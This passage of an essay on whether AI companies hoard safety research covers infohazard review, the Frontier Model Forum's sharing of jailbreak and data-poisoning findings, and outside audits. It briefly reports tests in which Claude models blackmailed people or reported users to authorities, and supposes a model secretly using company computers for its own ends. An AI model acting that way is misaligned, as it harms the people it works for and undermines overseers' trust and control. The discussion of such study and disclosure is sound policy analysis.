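The older example, General Motors, is weaker. The company knew about an ignition switch that could turn off a moving car's engine and airbags, but didn't recall the cars until about ten years later. It eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. General Motors was hiding a defect in its own cars, whereas a hoarder hides a remedy that others could use, so the case is closer to an AI company that suppresses bad news about its own model.

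### Whether safety is worth hoarding

One reader of the post doubted that companies could gain much by hoarding research on catastrophic risks. A business wants an AI model that won't leak its data, but it has less reason to care if a supplier slightly raises the chance of human extinction, because almost all of that risk falls on other people. Even a perfectly altruistic customer would have no reason to reward a company for keeping such research to itself, since publishing it would make everyone's models safer.

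The author replied, and the reader agreed, that the two kinds of safety overlap. For example, a model that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes wastes money and may also be an early sign of something worse. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to keep secret the methods that make models more reliable in daily use, and a weaker reason to withhold research that matters only for preventing catastrophes.

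Another commenter pointed out that much of the safety research at AI companies is about scalable oversight, or how people can supervise models on tasks too hard for them to check directly. These methods also improve capabilities, so companies probably don't want to publish them by default. The author had no good way to separate safety from capabilities, but thought a trusted intermediary might be able to judge which details were safe to share.

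Readers also disagreed about whether Anthropic was criticised fairly after it published tests in which its Claude models blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities. One thought journalists had punished the company for its openness. Another had understood Anthropic to be presenting the reporting of users as a desirable feature, which would make the criticism fair. A third pointed out that Anthropic's document listed this behaviour among "concerning extremes". Whether or not the criticism was fair, other companies could see that publishing such tests leads to hostile headlines.

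### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share findings with each other without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement, which the organisation described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

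- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks and weaknesses that let someone poison the training data;
- threats from people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Frontier Model Forum members may use what they learn from each other only for the nine safety and security purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company could use a competitor's report of a jailbreak to improve its own safeguards or design a new test. This restriction addresses a gap in Thane Ruthenis's rule, under which a listener could keep an idea quiet but still use it. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the restriction would be enforced.

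By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and computer security that could have harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to share some tools more widely but considered them too hazardous to publish. In May, it reported that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures.

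Academics, independent alignment researchers and companies outside the group, such as xAI, had no access to the private channel. The plan was to try sharing with other leading AI companies first and to explore exchanges with governments. The law is one obstacle. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, who directs the organisation, told a US House subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

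The agreement also leaves out most capabilities insights. It covers what a model can do and how people might attack it, but not how to train a better one. The imaginary researcher's method of ordering training texts wouldn't fit any of the three categories. Leaving out such ideas is sensible, since the members are the companies best able to use them, but each company still decides alone what to do with them.

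It is less clear whether members share methods for making models safe. *On closed-door AI safety research* noted in 2025 that the public description didn't seem to include alignment or control techniques. The safety protocols that members have exchanged since then may include such techniques, but the organisation hasn't said.

A commenter on that post warned that while some industry groups are powerful and independent, others are a cheap way to get good publicity, and asked about this one's budget, staff and board. The author admitted relying mostly on the organisation's own account, which is still the main source on what the arrangement has achieved.

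### When the reviewer also competes

Conjecture designed its infohazard policy to keep capabilities insights from spreading, and published it to encourage accountability, cooperation and better policies elsewhere. Company review can work well for containing such insights, because keeping them private is often in the company's commercial interest too. For other kinds of results, commercial interest can conflict with the purpose of the review.

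| Result | What would benefit the company | What would make AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Keep it private and use it | Keep it private, and preferably unused |
| A method that makes models more reliable | Keep it private | Share it, unless it advances capabilities too much |
| An effective but expensive safeguard | Say nothing | Publish it |
| Evidence that the company's own model misbehaves | Say nothing | Publish it |
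| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Fix its own model first | Warn the other companies privately |

Infohazard policies were written for the case in the first row, but even there the interests match only in part. An AI company that keeps a training method secret can still use it to build a stronger model. Conjecture also wanted to be ahead in some capabilities, but its conflict was milder because it was a small startup, whereas a large company could apply the method to its next model immediately.

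Secrecy about training methods reveals very little about a company's motives. It is better evidence when a company publishes results that harm its own business, as Anthropic did with its tests of whether AI models would resort to blackmail. But outsiders see only the unflattering results that a company chose to release, and can't tell what share of all its unflattering results they represent.

Even a strict review of papers can't stop every leak. In the discussion of Anthropic's *Core Views*, one commenter put about a 30% chance on OpenAI having developed ChatGPT partly because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, which Anthropic had not yet released. Another argued that knowing something is possible is often most of what a competitor needs. The former OpenAI employee who described the Superalignment team also said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".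 If ideas spread this way among companies in the same city, review may mainly keep those ideas from academics and independent researchers.

Company review also provides less accountability than Conjecture's published rules did. The anonymous critics of 2023 could object to the power of Conjecture's chief executive because they had read the policy that gave it to him. Nobody outside Anthropic can make a similar criticism of its infohazard procedure. Companies have done better at working together. Six competitors signed a common agreement within three years of Conjecture's attempt, although it covers a much narrower range of information.

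*On closed-door AI safety research* considers a law requiring companies to publish safety research, but warns that they might relabel the work as capabilities research or do less of it. It also suggests letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a nondisclosure agreement. This seems more promising, because an auditor can compare the stated reason for withholding a paper with the paper itself. If a quarter of the papers a company withheld as dangerous were harmless, an auditor who could recognise the harmless ones and read ten withheld papers at random would have about a 6% chance of finding none. The audit wouldn't catch research that staff never wrote up because they expected the company to reject it.
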